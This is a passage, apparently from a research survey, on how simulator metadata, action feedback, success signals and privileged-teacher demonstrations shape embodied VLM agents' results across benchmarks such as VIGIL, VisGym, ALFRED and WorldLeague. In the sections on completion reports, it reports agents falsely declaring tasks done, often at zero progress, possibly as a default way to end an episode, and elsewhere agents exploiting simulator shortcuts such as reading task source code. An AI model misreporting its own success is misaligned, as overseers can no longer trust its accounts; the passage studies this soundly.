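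Recognising an object and measuring it are separate skills. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents without simulator state on ten tasks where the main difficulty was choosing the right object. It counted a task only if the agent succeeded in all three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the right object in nine tasks but completed only one. GPT-6 Astra completed all ten, but only two of five harder manipulation tasks, which included opening a microwave and wiping up a spill.

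In the same study, adding calibrated depth images to colour images and robot readings raised GPT-6 Astra's score from five to seven out of ten short manipulation tasks, and Claude Opus 5's from one to three. The tasks specified the relevant object, so the depth images probably helped the agents measure distances. Exact object state also provides those distances, so a higher score with it is weak evidence that an agent failed to recognise what was in front of it.

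### How access changes an agent's behaviour

Agents also go about a task differently when they can read the simulator's state. In a sample of 1,489 attempts from the *Embodied First Exam*, Wang and colleagues found that agents used programs to compute the robot's movements in 82% of attempts in the Privileged setting. In the Standard setting, agents used direct control in 61% of attempts, sending a short movement and looking at the new images or readings before choosing the next one. When the world kept moving, they used a program in 97% of attempts, presumably because the model was too slow to choose each movement itself.

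GPT-6 Astra attempted a task that involved putting three bottles in a bin, both with and without privileged access. With access, it read the task's source code, wrote a script to grasp the bottles and pass them between the robot's arms, and submitted its answer after five minutes. Without access, it checked the camera images after every command, knocked over a bottle, picked it up again, and finished about 30 seconds before the time limit.

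In 64% of the solved Privileged trials in RoboARC, the agent scripted positions from the state and geometry, then corrected them over a few attempts. In another 31%, it used a motion planner, a program that searches for a collision-free path. The median solved trial ran the simulation seven times between resets, so Privileged success doesn't usually come from trying thousands of random movements.

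Simulator access can also give an agent a shortcut that has little to do with object positions. In simulated football, the agent reused the opposing team's walking program, which came with the simulator, in all five Privileged wins. A Privileged score is therefore an imperfect estimate of how an agent would do with perfect perception.

### Privileged and sensor-only tracks in a contest

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) set 50 household tasks and ran a Standard track and a Privileged track. Privileged entries could query the simulator for anything, including object poses. Standard entries could use only colour and depth images, the robot's joint readings, and object masks. A real camera doesn't supply masks, so even the Standard track included some metadata. Both tracks allowed privileged information during training.

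Standard entries took the top four places on the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025). On held-out tests, the winner fully completed 12.4% of tasks and met 26% of the goal conditions on average. The best Privileged entry came fifth, with 5.2% and 9%. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, built on an existing model, Pi0.5, to train a policy that converts images into movements.

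This ranking shows that access to metadata doesn't guarantee a better result, since a team also needs a method that can turn exact positions into successful movements. It doesn't show that exact state is useless or harmful, because the teams used different methods and only three of the 18 entries were Privileged. Results also varied widely within the Standard track, where several teams completed no tasks. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) has a single track with colour images, depth and joint readings, so it no longer provides masks or a privileged group for comparison.

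## Messages that an action worked or a task is done

Action feedback is a message from the environment about whether the last action worked, sometimes with the reason for a failure. An agent that receives it after every step doesn't have to check its results by sight. After sending the command "open fridge", for example, the agent can read "success" in the environment's reply instead of comparing the new image with the previous one to find out whether the door is open.

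The reason given for a failure can also reveal part of the scene. If an agent tries to put a mug in the sink and the reply is "the sink is full", it learns about the dishes without seeing them. AsgardBench prevents this by reporting only whether an action succeeded or failed. But an agent can still learn about the scene from success or failure alone, because it chooses which action to try, as with "pick up the apple" in EB-Habitat.

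If the simulator checks the goal after every step and sends a message or ends the episode once the goal is met, the agent never has to decide whether it has finished the task. Understanding an environment includes judging what an action did and whether a goal is met. An agent that gets both answers from the simulator can score well without making either judgement.

### Puzzles drawn as images and as text

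*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) measured how much the environment's text replies contribute to a model's success. VisGym is a set of 17 environments for testing and training VLMs, including mazes, jigsaws and a simulated robot arm. At each step, the model receives the instruction and the full history of images, its own actions and the environment's text replies, such as "executed" or "Cannot move into a wall". With these replies, Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 12 models tested, solved 46.6% of episodes at the easy setting and 26.0% at the hard one.

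The researchers then ran controlled tests on four models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V. In one test, they redrew four puzzles in text characters:

- Maze 2D, in which the model steers to a target
- Sliding Block, in which it slides blocks into a given arrangement
- Patch Reassembly, in which it fits pieces into a grid
- Matchstick Equation, in which it moves matchsticks to correct a sum

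GPT-5 did much better with text than with images on most of these puzzles, and its success rate was often three to four times as high. With text, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on one puzzle, worse on another and about the same on two. The two open-weight models did poorly with both versions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a general weakness in planning over many steps.

In all four puzzles, the image already shows everything the model needs, so GPT-5's gains with the text version must come from the form of the input, not from added information. With text, the model doesn't have to extract the puzzle's layout from pixels. The text doesn't also save it a search, as a list of all the objects in a room would.

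Matchstick Equation is the exception, a puzzle on which all four models did substantially better with images. Its text version draws each digit as a large shape made of many small characters, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the irregular shapes and spacing made it hard for the models to read. To read a 7, the model has to recognise a shape that extends over several lines of text, which is a visual task presented awkwardly as text. Text seems to help when it states what is in a scene, as `isOpen: False` does, but can hinder when it only draws the scene.

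### Noticing that a move failed

In another test, the researchers removed the environment's text replies from Maze 2D, Maze 3D, Sliding Block and Matchstick Equation. These replies normally indicate when the model has walked into a wall or tried to slide a block into an occupied space. Without them, the average success rate of all four models fell. Wang and colleagues conclude that current VLMs "depend heavily on text-based feedback".

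The view stays the same after a blocked move, so the images still contain the missing information. This makes the result fairly good evidence that the models relied on the replies. But the replies also covered badly formatted commands, which leave the image unchanged too, so part of the drop may come from models no longer knowing they had made a formatting error.

A model might miss a failed move because it compares images poorly. Wang and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 pairs of images, each with the start and the solution of a puzzle, and asked whether the two looked exactly the same. The two images always differed, but Gemini said they were the same for 57% of the pairs from Matchstick Equation and 80% of those from a puzzle about ordering zoomed-in views. It made this mistake for only 2% of the jigsaw pairs. A fridge door swinging open changes a large part of the image, so a model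 would probably notice it more often than a displaced matchstick.

Models don't always make good use of the replies. In one maze, Claude Sonnet 4 received a message that it couldn't move into a wall, then returned to the same spot nine observations later and tried the same move again. Models also often gave up after learning that their moves were invalid. They did so less often without the replies, which therefore seem to have led some models to quit too early. The replies still raised the average success rate.

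### Reporting completion without a success signal

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced VIGIL, a benchmark that gives the agent no messages that an action worked or a task is done. Its 1,000 episodes run in automatically generated houses in AI2-THOR and cover eight types of task. Four types test a single ability within 5 to 20 steps: clicking on a named object, approaching one, finding one, or identifying its state. The other four combine these abilities over 25 to 40 steps, for example by having the agent find an object, walk to it and open it.

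At each step, the agent receives one first-person colour image. It can move, look up or down, or act on an object by choosing a pixel in the image. It gets no map, masks, position or success signal. It keeps a text record of up to 20 earlier turns, but no earlier images. This means it can't compare two images to notice that a fridge door has moved, and has to rely on whatever it wrote down about the door.

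The agent must end each episode with a report, which consists of a status such as "success", "fail", "open" or "off" and a short justification. Many benchmarks use a plain stop command instead, which shows when an agent stopped but not what it believed. VIGIL's evaluator compares the report with the simulator's hidden state and computes two scores:

- W = 1 if the world is in the goal state at the end, and 0 otherwise.
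- B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent's last action is a report that matches the state, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that opens the fridge and then keeps moving until it runs out of steps has W = 1 and B = 0. An agent that fails and reports the failure has reported correctly, but it still gets B = 0 because the goal isn't met. Averaged over many episodes, W − B is the share in which the agent reached the goal but didn't report it correctly.

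Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. Of Doubao's 404 episodes that ended in the goal state, 17 had no report and 16 had a wrong one. Of InternVL's 399, 201 had no report and 24 had a wrong one. Most of InternVL's actions after reaching the goal were navigation commands. A benchmark that ended each episode automatically would have rated the two models almost equally, because the simulator would have detected that the task was done, which InternVL often failed to do.

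The next table shows how differently five of the models behaved. The last two columns are shares of all episodes. The rows don't add up to 100% because agents sometimes correctly reported a failure.

| Model | W | B | False report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% | 18.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 10.5% |
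| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% | 7.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | about 10% | 71.7% |

An agent can have a small gap between W and B and still be a poor judge of its own success. Claude Sonnet 4 has a gap of only 4.1 percentage points, but it submitted a report in 92% of the episodes in which it hadn't reached the goal. It rarely missed a success because it almost always submitted a report.

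Perception also explains only part of InternVL's low score. When Chen and colleagues recalculated B as if every episode had ended with the report "success", InternVL's score rose from 17.4% to 29.1%, which closes about half of the gap with a rule that involves no looking. The same recalculation raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 10 points and lowered the scores of the other eight models in the main comparison.

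### False reports of success

The evaluator also tracks the agent's progress towards the goal. Across the ten main models, 65% to 88% of false success reports came at zero progress, meaning the agent had moved no closer to the target and changed nothing relevant to the task. Claude Sonnet 4 made 650 false success reports in 1,000 episodes, 88% of them at zero progress. Near misses, in which the agent had almost finished, were rare or absent.

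Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may misjudge the scene or may use a success report as a default way to leave the episode. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. An agent with zero progress may also have tried to do the task. When the task is only to click on a named object, clicking on the wrong one presumably counts as zero progress, and the agent could then report success because it mistook that object for the right one.

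The tasks where the agent reports an object's state test perception more directly, because the object is in view from the start and the agent doesn't have to change anything. For these tasks, W records only whether the object is in view at the end. When the object was in view, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the right state 95% of the time, GPT-5.4 78% and Claude Sonnet 4 62%. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time. In one episode with a closed microwave, Gemini and GPT-5.4 reported it as closed and Doubao as open.

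Even here, a low score can have other causes. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model trained for robotics, had the object in view in 94.4% of these episodes but scored 0% on B. It output only "success" or "fail" and never used the labels for an object's state.

### Two added signals and ten models

Chen and colleagues then tested whether feedback would fix these problems. After each action, the agent received two yes-or-no signals: `too_far`, if it had tried to act on an object more than 1.5 metres away, and `path_blocked`, if an obstacle had stopped it. Neither signal indicates whether the goal is met. The table shows how the scores changed, in percentage points, and how often an obstacle stopped the agent in an average episode.

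| Model | Change in W | Change in B | Blocked moves without signals | Blocked moves with signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.3 | +12.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking mode | +4.0 | +1.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | +3.0 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
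| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +2.6 | +3.0 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | 11.9 | 7.4 |

Four models gained 12 to 13 points in B, while the other six gained 3 or less. The large gains seem real, because in repeated runs of 20 open-weight configurations, B stayed within 1 point of its average for 19 of them. Gains of 1 or 2 points could be partly noise.

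These results are hard to explain if VLM agents all depend on being told what their actions do because they can't see it. Doubao and InternVL reached the goal equally often without the two signals. With them, Doubao's success rate rose by 12 percentage points, while InternVL's hardly changed. InternVL did use the signals, since it ran into obstacles less often and almost stopped repeating failed commands. This didn't help it succeed more often because its main problem was not reporting when it had finished.

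With the signals, Claude Sonnet 4's episodes lasted 10.8 steps on average, up from 6.8. Its false reports fell by 23 points, but its success rate barely rose and more of its episodes ended without a report. Qwen3.6-27B gained more in B than in W. Its missing reports fell by 17.6 points, perhaps because it wasted fewer steps on blocked paths and had time left to finish. Whether feedback helps thus depends on what was limiting the agent before, which may be navigation, stopping too early or not stopping at all.

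The size of the gains may also depend on VIGIL's design. An agent with access to its earlier images could notice a blocked path by comparing two views, so it might benefit less from `path_blocked`. Gemini and Doubao did better with the signals, but both completed many tasks without them, so the results don't show that these models need feedback to act.

### Removing the message that a task is done

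Neither of VIGIL's added signals covers the goal itself. *Inhabitant* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2026) tested messages about the goal in November 2026, with much newer models. Its agent directs a simulated human body through household tasks, such as putting a toy airplane in a box. The agent specifies positions, paths or poses for the next few seconds of movement, and the simulator carries them out. The agent can then keep the result or return to the previous state and try again.

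After each attempt, the agent learns from a success check whether the whole task is done, and receives eight images taken from outside its body. It can also request measurements, such as the distance between a hand and a cube. With this information, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 74 of 75 tasks.

The researchers removed the success check on a subset of 20 tasks, both with and without the measurements.

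| Available to the agent | With the success check | Without it | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and measurements | 95% | 85% | 10 |
| Images only | 85% | 70% | 15 |

The agent usually failed by stopping before the task was done. With the check, it completed two more tasks when it had measurements and three more when it didn't. These results fit the idea that measurements can partly replace the check, but the evidence is weak because the difference is only one task and Zhang and colleagues ran each task only once.

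In every condition, including "images only", the agent could read a text description of the scene that gave the positions and sizes of the objects and the body. Its success rate from images alone would probably be lower than 70%.

The check also gives the agent information that no camera could supply. Each task has an exact success rule that the agent never sees. To count as sitting, for example, the body must keep its pelvis 5 to 35 cm above the seat for one second, with its trunk within 45 degrees of vertical. An agent might see that the body is sitting but not know whether the posture meets the rule. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check from all 75 tasks, Opus 5.5 completed 65. It declared 72 tasks done and was wrong about seven, most of which involved throws or final postures. Some of the loss may therefore reflect uncertainty about the rule more than poor perception, so the loss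 is weaker evidence that the agent relies on metadata.

Opus 5.5 was right about 90% of the time when it declared a task done, but it had the measurements to check its work. Agents with less information have done far worse. *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) tests eight VLMs on WorldLeague, a set of 60 simulated robot tasks. The models see camera images and control the robot with movement commands. They learn whether each movement was completed or why it stopped, but not whether they have met the goal. The models ended 279 episodes by declaring the task done. They had met the goal in 41 of these, made some progress in 42 and scored zero in 196. Eight of the 41 were episodes of a task whose goal was already met at the start.

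The strongest models were better at judging whether a task was done. Claude Fable 5.2 was right in 13 of the 36 cases where it declared a task done and GPT-6.1-Sol in 9 of 17, while Qwen3.8-27B was right in 2 of 56. These tasks are much harder than those in *Inhabitant*, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. Some models may also have declared a task done just to end a hopeless episode, as Chen and colleagues suspect in VIGIL.

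### What a real robot can feel

Withholding feedback may make a test unrealistic, since a real robot can also detect that something has gone wrong from its own joint and force readings. Chen and colleagues modelled their two signals on such readings. WorldLeague's messages about joint limits, blocked arms and blocked paths are similar, as are the receipts that Fang and colleagues use.

The objection holds for these messages, but not for everything a simulator can report. The next table compares some common messages with what a robot's sensors other than its colour camera could supply.

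| Message | Physical counterpart | What the robot still has to see |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is at a joint limit | Joint readings | Nothing |
| The path or the arm is blocked | Motor effort, contact sensors, or a movement that falls short | What the obstacle is |
| The object is too far away | The arm's known reach and a depth measurement | Which object is the target |
| The object is in the gripper | Gripper opening and force | Whether it is the right object |
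| The fridge is open | The path of the hand while it holds the handle | Whether the door stayed open |
| The sink is full | None on most robots | What is in the sink |
| The task is done | None | Whether every part of the goal is met |

Messages about the robot's own body have the closest physical counterparts. Messages about the state of other objects usually have partial counterparts at best, though a fridge with a door sensor connected to the robot is an exception. A message that the task is done generally has no counterpart. Physical counterparts may also be less reliable than the simulated messages. The simulator computes `too_far` from exact positions, whereas a real robot would have to estimate the distance to the object and might only discover a mistake when its gripper closes without grasping anything.

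The word "success" also means different things at different levels of control. If AI2-THOR reports success after a command to open the fridge, the door is open. If a robot's controller reports that it has completed a movement, the hand has reached its target, but it may have slipped off the handle on the way. In WorldLeague, the model Jev-1.14.0 completed 95% of the movements it started but solved only the one task whose goal was already met at the start. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 71% of its movements and solved nine tasks.

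Feedback that a real robot could get may still matter a great deal. Zhou and colleagues hid the outcome of each movement, the reasons for failures and the recovery hints from GPT-6.1-Sol on two tasks. On one, its score fell from 100 to 0 because it reached the limit of 52 decisions without confirming the object's placement. With feedback, it had finished at decision 41. On the other, it scored 33 with or without the feedback. The drop to 0 may be partly chance, because each result comes from a single episode, and GPT-6.1-Sol's score changed on 11 of 60 tasks when the researchers repeated the benchmark with a different random seed.

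A message that a movement failed is also of limited use unless the agent can find an alternative. The recovery step that Bang and colleagues propose is meant to help it find one. GPT-6.1-Sol repeated the exact command after only 13 of 1,382 stopped movements, so it evidently used the messages. In 61% of cases, though, it had the same kind of problem again within its next three decisions.

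## Demonstrations made by planners that see everything

Metadata can also shape an agent that never receives any at test time. Many agents learn by behaviour cloning, which means copying the actions in recorded demonstrations. In a simulator, the demonstrator is often a program that reads the full state of the scene, while the agent trained on its demonstrations has only a camera. The imitation gap is the loss in performance that arises when a learner copies an expert that has more information.

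### ALFRED's planner

The demonstrations in ALFRED, a benchmark of household instructions, come from such an expert. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) describe each room in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for facts, actions and goals. The description covers the agent, the objects and their states, and the effect of every action. The goal is a condition, such as a heated potato resting on a table top. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, using the full state of the room and an exact model of how each action changes it.

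The dataset contains 8,055 of these demonstrations, which average 50 steps each and total 428,322 image-action pairs. When an action involves an object, the simulator also supplies the object's mask. During training, a model receives the instruction and the camera images and learns to output the planner's action and the object's mask.

The images show the reason for many of these actions. If the agent is holding a potato in front of a closed microwave, the image shows why the next step is to open the door. But ALFRED sometimes puts a fork inside a drawer, and the planner goes straight to that drawer because it has the fork's location. If all the drawers are closed, the images don't show why the planner chose that one. To predict the choice, a model can only memorise the training rooms or learn where forks usually are.

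ALFRED's step-by-step instructions probably give the agent some of the information the planner had. People watched a video of each demonstration and wrote instructions such as "Walk to the coffee maker on the right." If they saw which drawer the fork came from, they could mention it. An agent that receives only the overall goal doesn't get this information.

### Two closed drawers

Suppose a spoon is in one of two identical closed drawers, and each drawer holds it in half of the training rooms. The expert reads the spoon's position and always opens the correct drawer. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved what a learner gets from copying such an expert:

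*C*(*a* | *o*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *o*) · *E*(*a* | *s*)

Here *E*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the expert takes action *a* in state *s*, and *C*(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the cloned agent takes it after observation *o*, which can include everything the agent has seen so far. The sum runs over all states that fit the observation, and *P*(*s* | *o*) is the fraction of training cases with observation *o* in which the state is *s*. So the cloned policy is the expert's policy averaged over the states that the agent cannot tell apart. This result assumes that the model can represent the average and that training finds the best fit.

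With both drawers closed, the cloned agent opens the left one with probability ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½. It picks at random, and neither more demonstrations nor a sharper camera would change this.

If the task allows only one opening, the cloned agent succeeds half the time, as does any other agent that has to choose between the closed drawers by sight. Their success rates can differ when the task allows a second opening. The expert never opens an empty drawer, so no demonstration shows what to do after opening one, and the formula doesn't determine an action for an observation that never occurs in training. If *q* is the probability that the agent then tries the other drawer, its overall success rate is ½ + ½*q*. In the table, *q* = ½ because the cloned agent is assumed to pick at random again. If it kept returning to the first drawer, *q* would be 0 and its success rate would stay at 50%.

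| Agent | One opening | Two openings |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with metadata | 100% | 100% |
| Cloned agent | 50% | 75% |
| Agent trained to look | 50% | 100% |

One way to supply the missing lesson is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learner acts and the expert gives the correct action for every situation the learner reaches. After the learner opens an empty left drawer, the expert would open the right one. The learner can copy this because it can see that the left drawer is empty. In ALFRED, though, the planner would need a new plan for each situation, and sometimes none exists. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of a learner that slices the only apple in the room when the task requires a whole one.

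DAgger also cannot teach an action whose only purpose is to gather information. Suppose the agent could see into both drawers by stepping to one side. It would then need to open only one. But the expert already has the spoon's position, so it never steps aside, whatever situation the learner is in. Walsman and colleagues call such experts "impossibly good", as Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Look Before You LEAP*.

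Copying can also make an agent very slow. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. A learner that sees only nearby cells copies the expert's average behavior, so it steps left or right at random until one end comes into view. If the ends are 10 cells away and the learner sees one cell in each direction, it needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking in one direction, and turning back if the goal isn't there, takes 19 on average.

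In another of their examples, the cloned agent would do better to ignore the expert. Opening one door earns 1 point but requires a code, which the agent can learn by trial and error. Three other doors are unlocked. One earns 2 points, and each of the others loses 2. The expert always opens the door that earns 2, but the cloned agent can't tell which one that is, so it picks an unlocked door at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. When the researchers ran a version of this task, agents trained by imitation scored −0.59, while agents trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error with rewards, scored 0.

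### What a privileged teacher costs and saves

Researchers still use privileged teachers because doing so can make training much faster. A teacher can supply the correct action at every step, while a reward may come only when the agent happens to complete a task. Only training requires the teacher's metadata, so the finished agent can run on its sensors alone.

Weihs and colleagues tested both sides of this trade-off in realistic simulated buildings. In point navigation, the agent receives the coordinates of its goal. In object navigation, which runs in a part of AI2-THOR, it receives only the type of object to find and has to search for it. The table shows success rates after 10% of training and at the end of training.

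| Training method | Point navigation, 10% | Point navigation, end | Object navigation, 10% | Object navigation, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 54.7% | 79.0% | 11.1% | 31.6% |
| Imitation only | 35.5% | 76.7% | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| Fixed mix of both | 56.7% | 78.2% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 67.3% | 88.2% | 22.7% | 29.9% |

Imitation alone did almost as well as reinforcement learning when the agent had the goal's coordinates, but less than half as well when it had to search. We would expect this from the imitation gap, though the two tasks also differ in simulator and difficulty.

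ADVISOR, the researchers' own method, imitates the expert where the learner could reproduce the expert's choice and uses rewards elsewhere. To tell these cases apart, it trains a second output of the network purely by imitation and measures the distance *d* between this output and the expert's action. The weight on imitation is *w* = *e*^(−*αd*), where *α* is a constant, and the weight on the reward is 1 − *w*.

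On the way to the two drawers, the expert and the imitating output agree, so *d* is close to 0 and *w* is close to 1. At the drawers, the expert is certain, but the imitating output is split evenly between them. With the distance measure the researchers used, *d* is ln 2 and *w* is 2^(−*α*), or 1/16 if *α* is 4. So the agent learns to walk mainly from the expert and to search mainly from rewards.

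In object navigation, ADVISOR had twice the success rate of reinforcement learning after 10% of training, but reinforcement learning was slightly ahead by the end. The teacher mainly sped up learning there. In point navigation, ADVISOR was still ahead at the end, by 9 percentage points.

### Objects outside the image in LangR

Hidden objects also affected which benchmarks Bang and colleagues could use to test their agent. *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) introduced LangR, short for Language Rearrangement. Its 150,000 training tasks, such as finding an apple and putting it in the fridge, require a simulated robot to explore a house. The robot chooses from 70 skills, such as `navigate(left counter)` and `pick(apple)`. The simulator carries out a valid skill directly, so the agent doesn't have to point to the apple in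 the image.

Bang and colleagues used LangR to train and test individual skills but left it out of their task evaluation. They explain that its trajectories often include interactions with objects that aren't visible, while their agent may act only on what it sees. Their agent also has to draw a box around each object it handles, which is impossible if the object is outside the image.

Their ALFRED evaluation avoids much of this problem because the agent follows the PDDL expert's actions during navigation and takes over only when it has to handle an object. The planner with full state therefore still guides the agent at test time. The evaluation can show how well the agent handles objects it has reached, but not whether it could find them.

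Despite the exclusion, an agent can complete some LangR tasks using a robot's own sensors. Szot and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent on LangR with a head camera, joint positions, a signal for whether the robot was holding something, and the robot's movement since the start. The agent had no map or other privileged information. It succeeded in 42% of 1,000 new tasks, compared with 25% for the next best method.

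Szot and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation with the same number of episodes. The imitation gap cannot explain this difference, because the demonstrations came from a fully trained copy of their agent, which had the same sensors as the learner.

### Demonstrations that include looking

If the problem is that experts never look around, demonstrations that include looking should help. Wang and colleagues tested this in VisGym by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight VLM, on demonstrations from programs that solve the puzzles.

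In Matchstick Rotation, the model has to move and turn a matchstick into a target position, but isn't told how far a command of a given size will move it. The standard demonstrations contained three partly random moves towards the target. The alternative ones began with two one-unit moves, which showed the effect of a unit, followed by one move to the target. The model succeeded in 32.9% of episodes after training on the standard demonstrations and 70.0% after training on the alternative ones. VisGym normally uses 70 test episodes per task, so these rates correspond to 23 and 49 successes, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

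In the second task, Mental Rotation, the model has to turn a 3D object to match a target orientation, though part of the object is always hidden. The standard demonstrations turned the object once around each axis to reach the target. The alternative demonstrations first made a full turn around each axis, so that every side came into view. With these, the success rate rose from 28.6% to 62.4%, according to Wang and colleagues' project page.

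The averaging formula suggests why this works. The exploratory moves are the same whatever the hidden state is, so a learner can copy them exactly. By the time the demonstration makes a move that depends on the hidden state, the earlier images have revealed much of that state. Behaviour cloning can therefore teach an agent to explore if the expert explores in the demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from longer demonstrations. They took the model that had learned to turn the object fully and trained it further on the standard demonstrations, and its performance got worse. This result rules out a lack of training on the standard demonstrations as the explanation. It is weaker evidence about length, because the standard demonstrations were still shorter. A stricter control would add the same number of uninformative turns to the standard demonstrations.

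### EMMA's text-based teacher

EMMA learned from two teachers with different amounts of privileged information. Yang and colleagues first trained the VLM InstructBLIP by behaviour cloning on about 170,000 examples from a rule-based planner that, like ALFRED's, had complete information about the room. The cloned model succeeded in 22% of ALFWorld's test tasks.

The second teacher was the language model text-davinci-003, which received the simulator's metadata about the scene as text. At every step, Yang and colleagues wrote the metadata in PDDL, and the TextWorld engine turned it into sentences.

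During training, the visual agent attempted a task from its images while the text copy tracked the same events. The language model then reviewed the attempt, noted what had gone wrong, and proposed a better action for each step. The training objective made the visual agent prefer these actions to its own. This process ran for up to 12 rounds, and the notes from earlier attempts helped the language model give better advice. The finished agent succeeded in 82% of tasks.

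This teacher could name everything in view without recognising it, but its text described only what the agent had observed, so it too had to search for a hidden spoon. The worked examples in its prompt show a search of one cabinet after another. A visual agent can copy such a search if it recognises what is in each cabinet. The teacher may still have had some hidden information, because its notes from an earlier attempt could include where an object had been.

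The rise from 22% to 82% doesn't measure the imitation gap, because more than the teacher changed. EMMA also received corrections in situations it had reached itself and trained with a different objective. In separate tests, its success rate fell when the researchers removed the teacher's reviews or replaced the objective with a more common one.

When acting, EMMA received only the instruction and the current image, but the simulator still had to resolve the numbered objects in EMMA's commands. Training with a privileged teacher therefore removed metadata from the agent's input but not from its action interface.

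### Recent remedies

One way to close the gap is to give the teacher less information. *RAIL* (2026) learns a shared representation that contains only what both the teacher and the student can infer from their observations, and trains the teacher to act on it. At the two drawers, such a teacher wouldn't know where the spoon was and would have to open one to find out. The student could copy this search. *RAIL* reports a smaller imitation gap than strong baselines and faster learning than reinforcement learning from pixels. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the same idea and reports better results than its baselines in two environments designed to expose the gap. However, the teacher's task becomes harder because it now has to learn to search.

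Language models have a similar problem when they learn from a copy of themselves that has seen the solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the best such student matches the teacher's answers averaged over the hidden information, the same result as for the drawers. More privileged information doesn't always make a better teacher. In *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026), teachers that saw a full solution did better than teachers that saw part of it when the solutions were short, but up to 9.1% worse when they were long.

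Another remedy is to teach the student to get the missing information on its own. Dai and colleagues studied VLMs that answer questions about small details in large photographs. The teacher receives an enlarged crop of the relevant region, while the student receives the whole image. That region typically takes up 1.1% of the student's visual input but 68% of the teacher's.

The teacher already had the crop of the image, so it never demonstrated zooming. Students trained with four published methods copied the teacher's confidence but did not have the crop. They answered yes to false claims about an image 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the model they started from. They also used the zoom tool on only 7% to 59% of questions, whereas the starting model used it on all of them.

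Dai and colleagues divide the student's error into a fitting error, which is the distance between the student and the averaged teacher, and an observation residual, which is the distance between the averaged teacher and the real one. More training can reduce the fitting error, but only a better view can reduce the residual. At the two closed drawers, the residual is ln 2, or one bit, and it falls to zero once the agent has looked into a drawer.

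The LEAP method trains the student to zoom as well as to answer. It rewards the student for choosing a region that overlaps with the teacher's crop, and makes zooming more likely on questions the student often gets wrong without zooming. It then uses the teacher's answers to train the student's answers. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way averaged 82.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 76.8% for one of the earlier methods, and still used its zoom tool on 87% of questions.

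LEAP still uses privileged information in training, but it uses part of that information to teach the student where to look. Its task is easier than searching a house, because the teacher's crop comes from the student's own image and the student can recover it with one zoom. A household agent may have to cross the room and open several drawers to get the information its teacher had from the start.

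## Tests that show whether an agent depends on metadata

Researchers can test what an agent's success depends on by removing the images, removing the metadata, or making the two disagree and seeing which one the agent follows. Removing the images, known as a blind test, is the easiest because the harness only has to leave them out of the model's input. However, the results are easy to misread, since an agent can succeed without images for reasons unrelated to metadata.

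### Three tests and four success rates

The first two tests are part of one experiment, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks under four conditions. The letters stand for the agent's success rates.

| | With metadata | Without metadata |
|---|---|---|
| **With images** | *B* (both) | *I* (images only) |
| **Without images** | *M* (metadata only) | *N* (neither) |

A blind test measures *B* − *M*, how much the images add when the agent also has metadata. Removing the metadata measures *B* − *I*, how much the metadata adds when the agent also has images. *I* − *N* and *M* − *N* measure what images and metadata each add on their own. *N* can be well above zero because an agent may complete some tasks by guessing or by using general knowledge about kitchens.

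A blind test alone cannot establish that an agent relies on metadata. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of tasks with images and metadata, 80% with metadata only, and 10% with neither. *B* − *M* is zero for both. The first agent ignores its images, so it succeeds in 10% of tasks when given only images. The second can work from either source, so it still succeeds in 80%. Only the first relies on metadata, and *I* is the only rate that differs between them.

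The four rates also show whether the two sources can replace each other:

interaction = *B* − *I* − *M* + *N*

For the agent that can work from either source, the interaction is −70 percentage points, because losing one source does not hurt its performance as long as the other remains. A positive value means the agent benefits from combining the two sources. This could happen if the text gives coordinates for numbered objects and the image shows which number belongs to the star.

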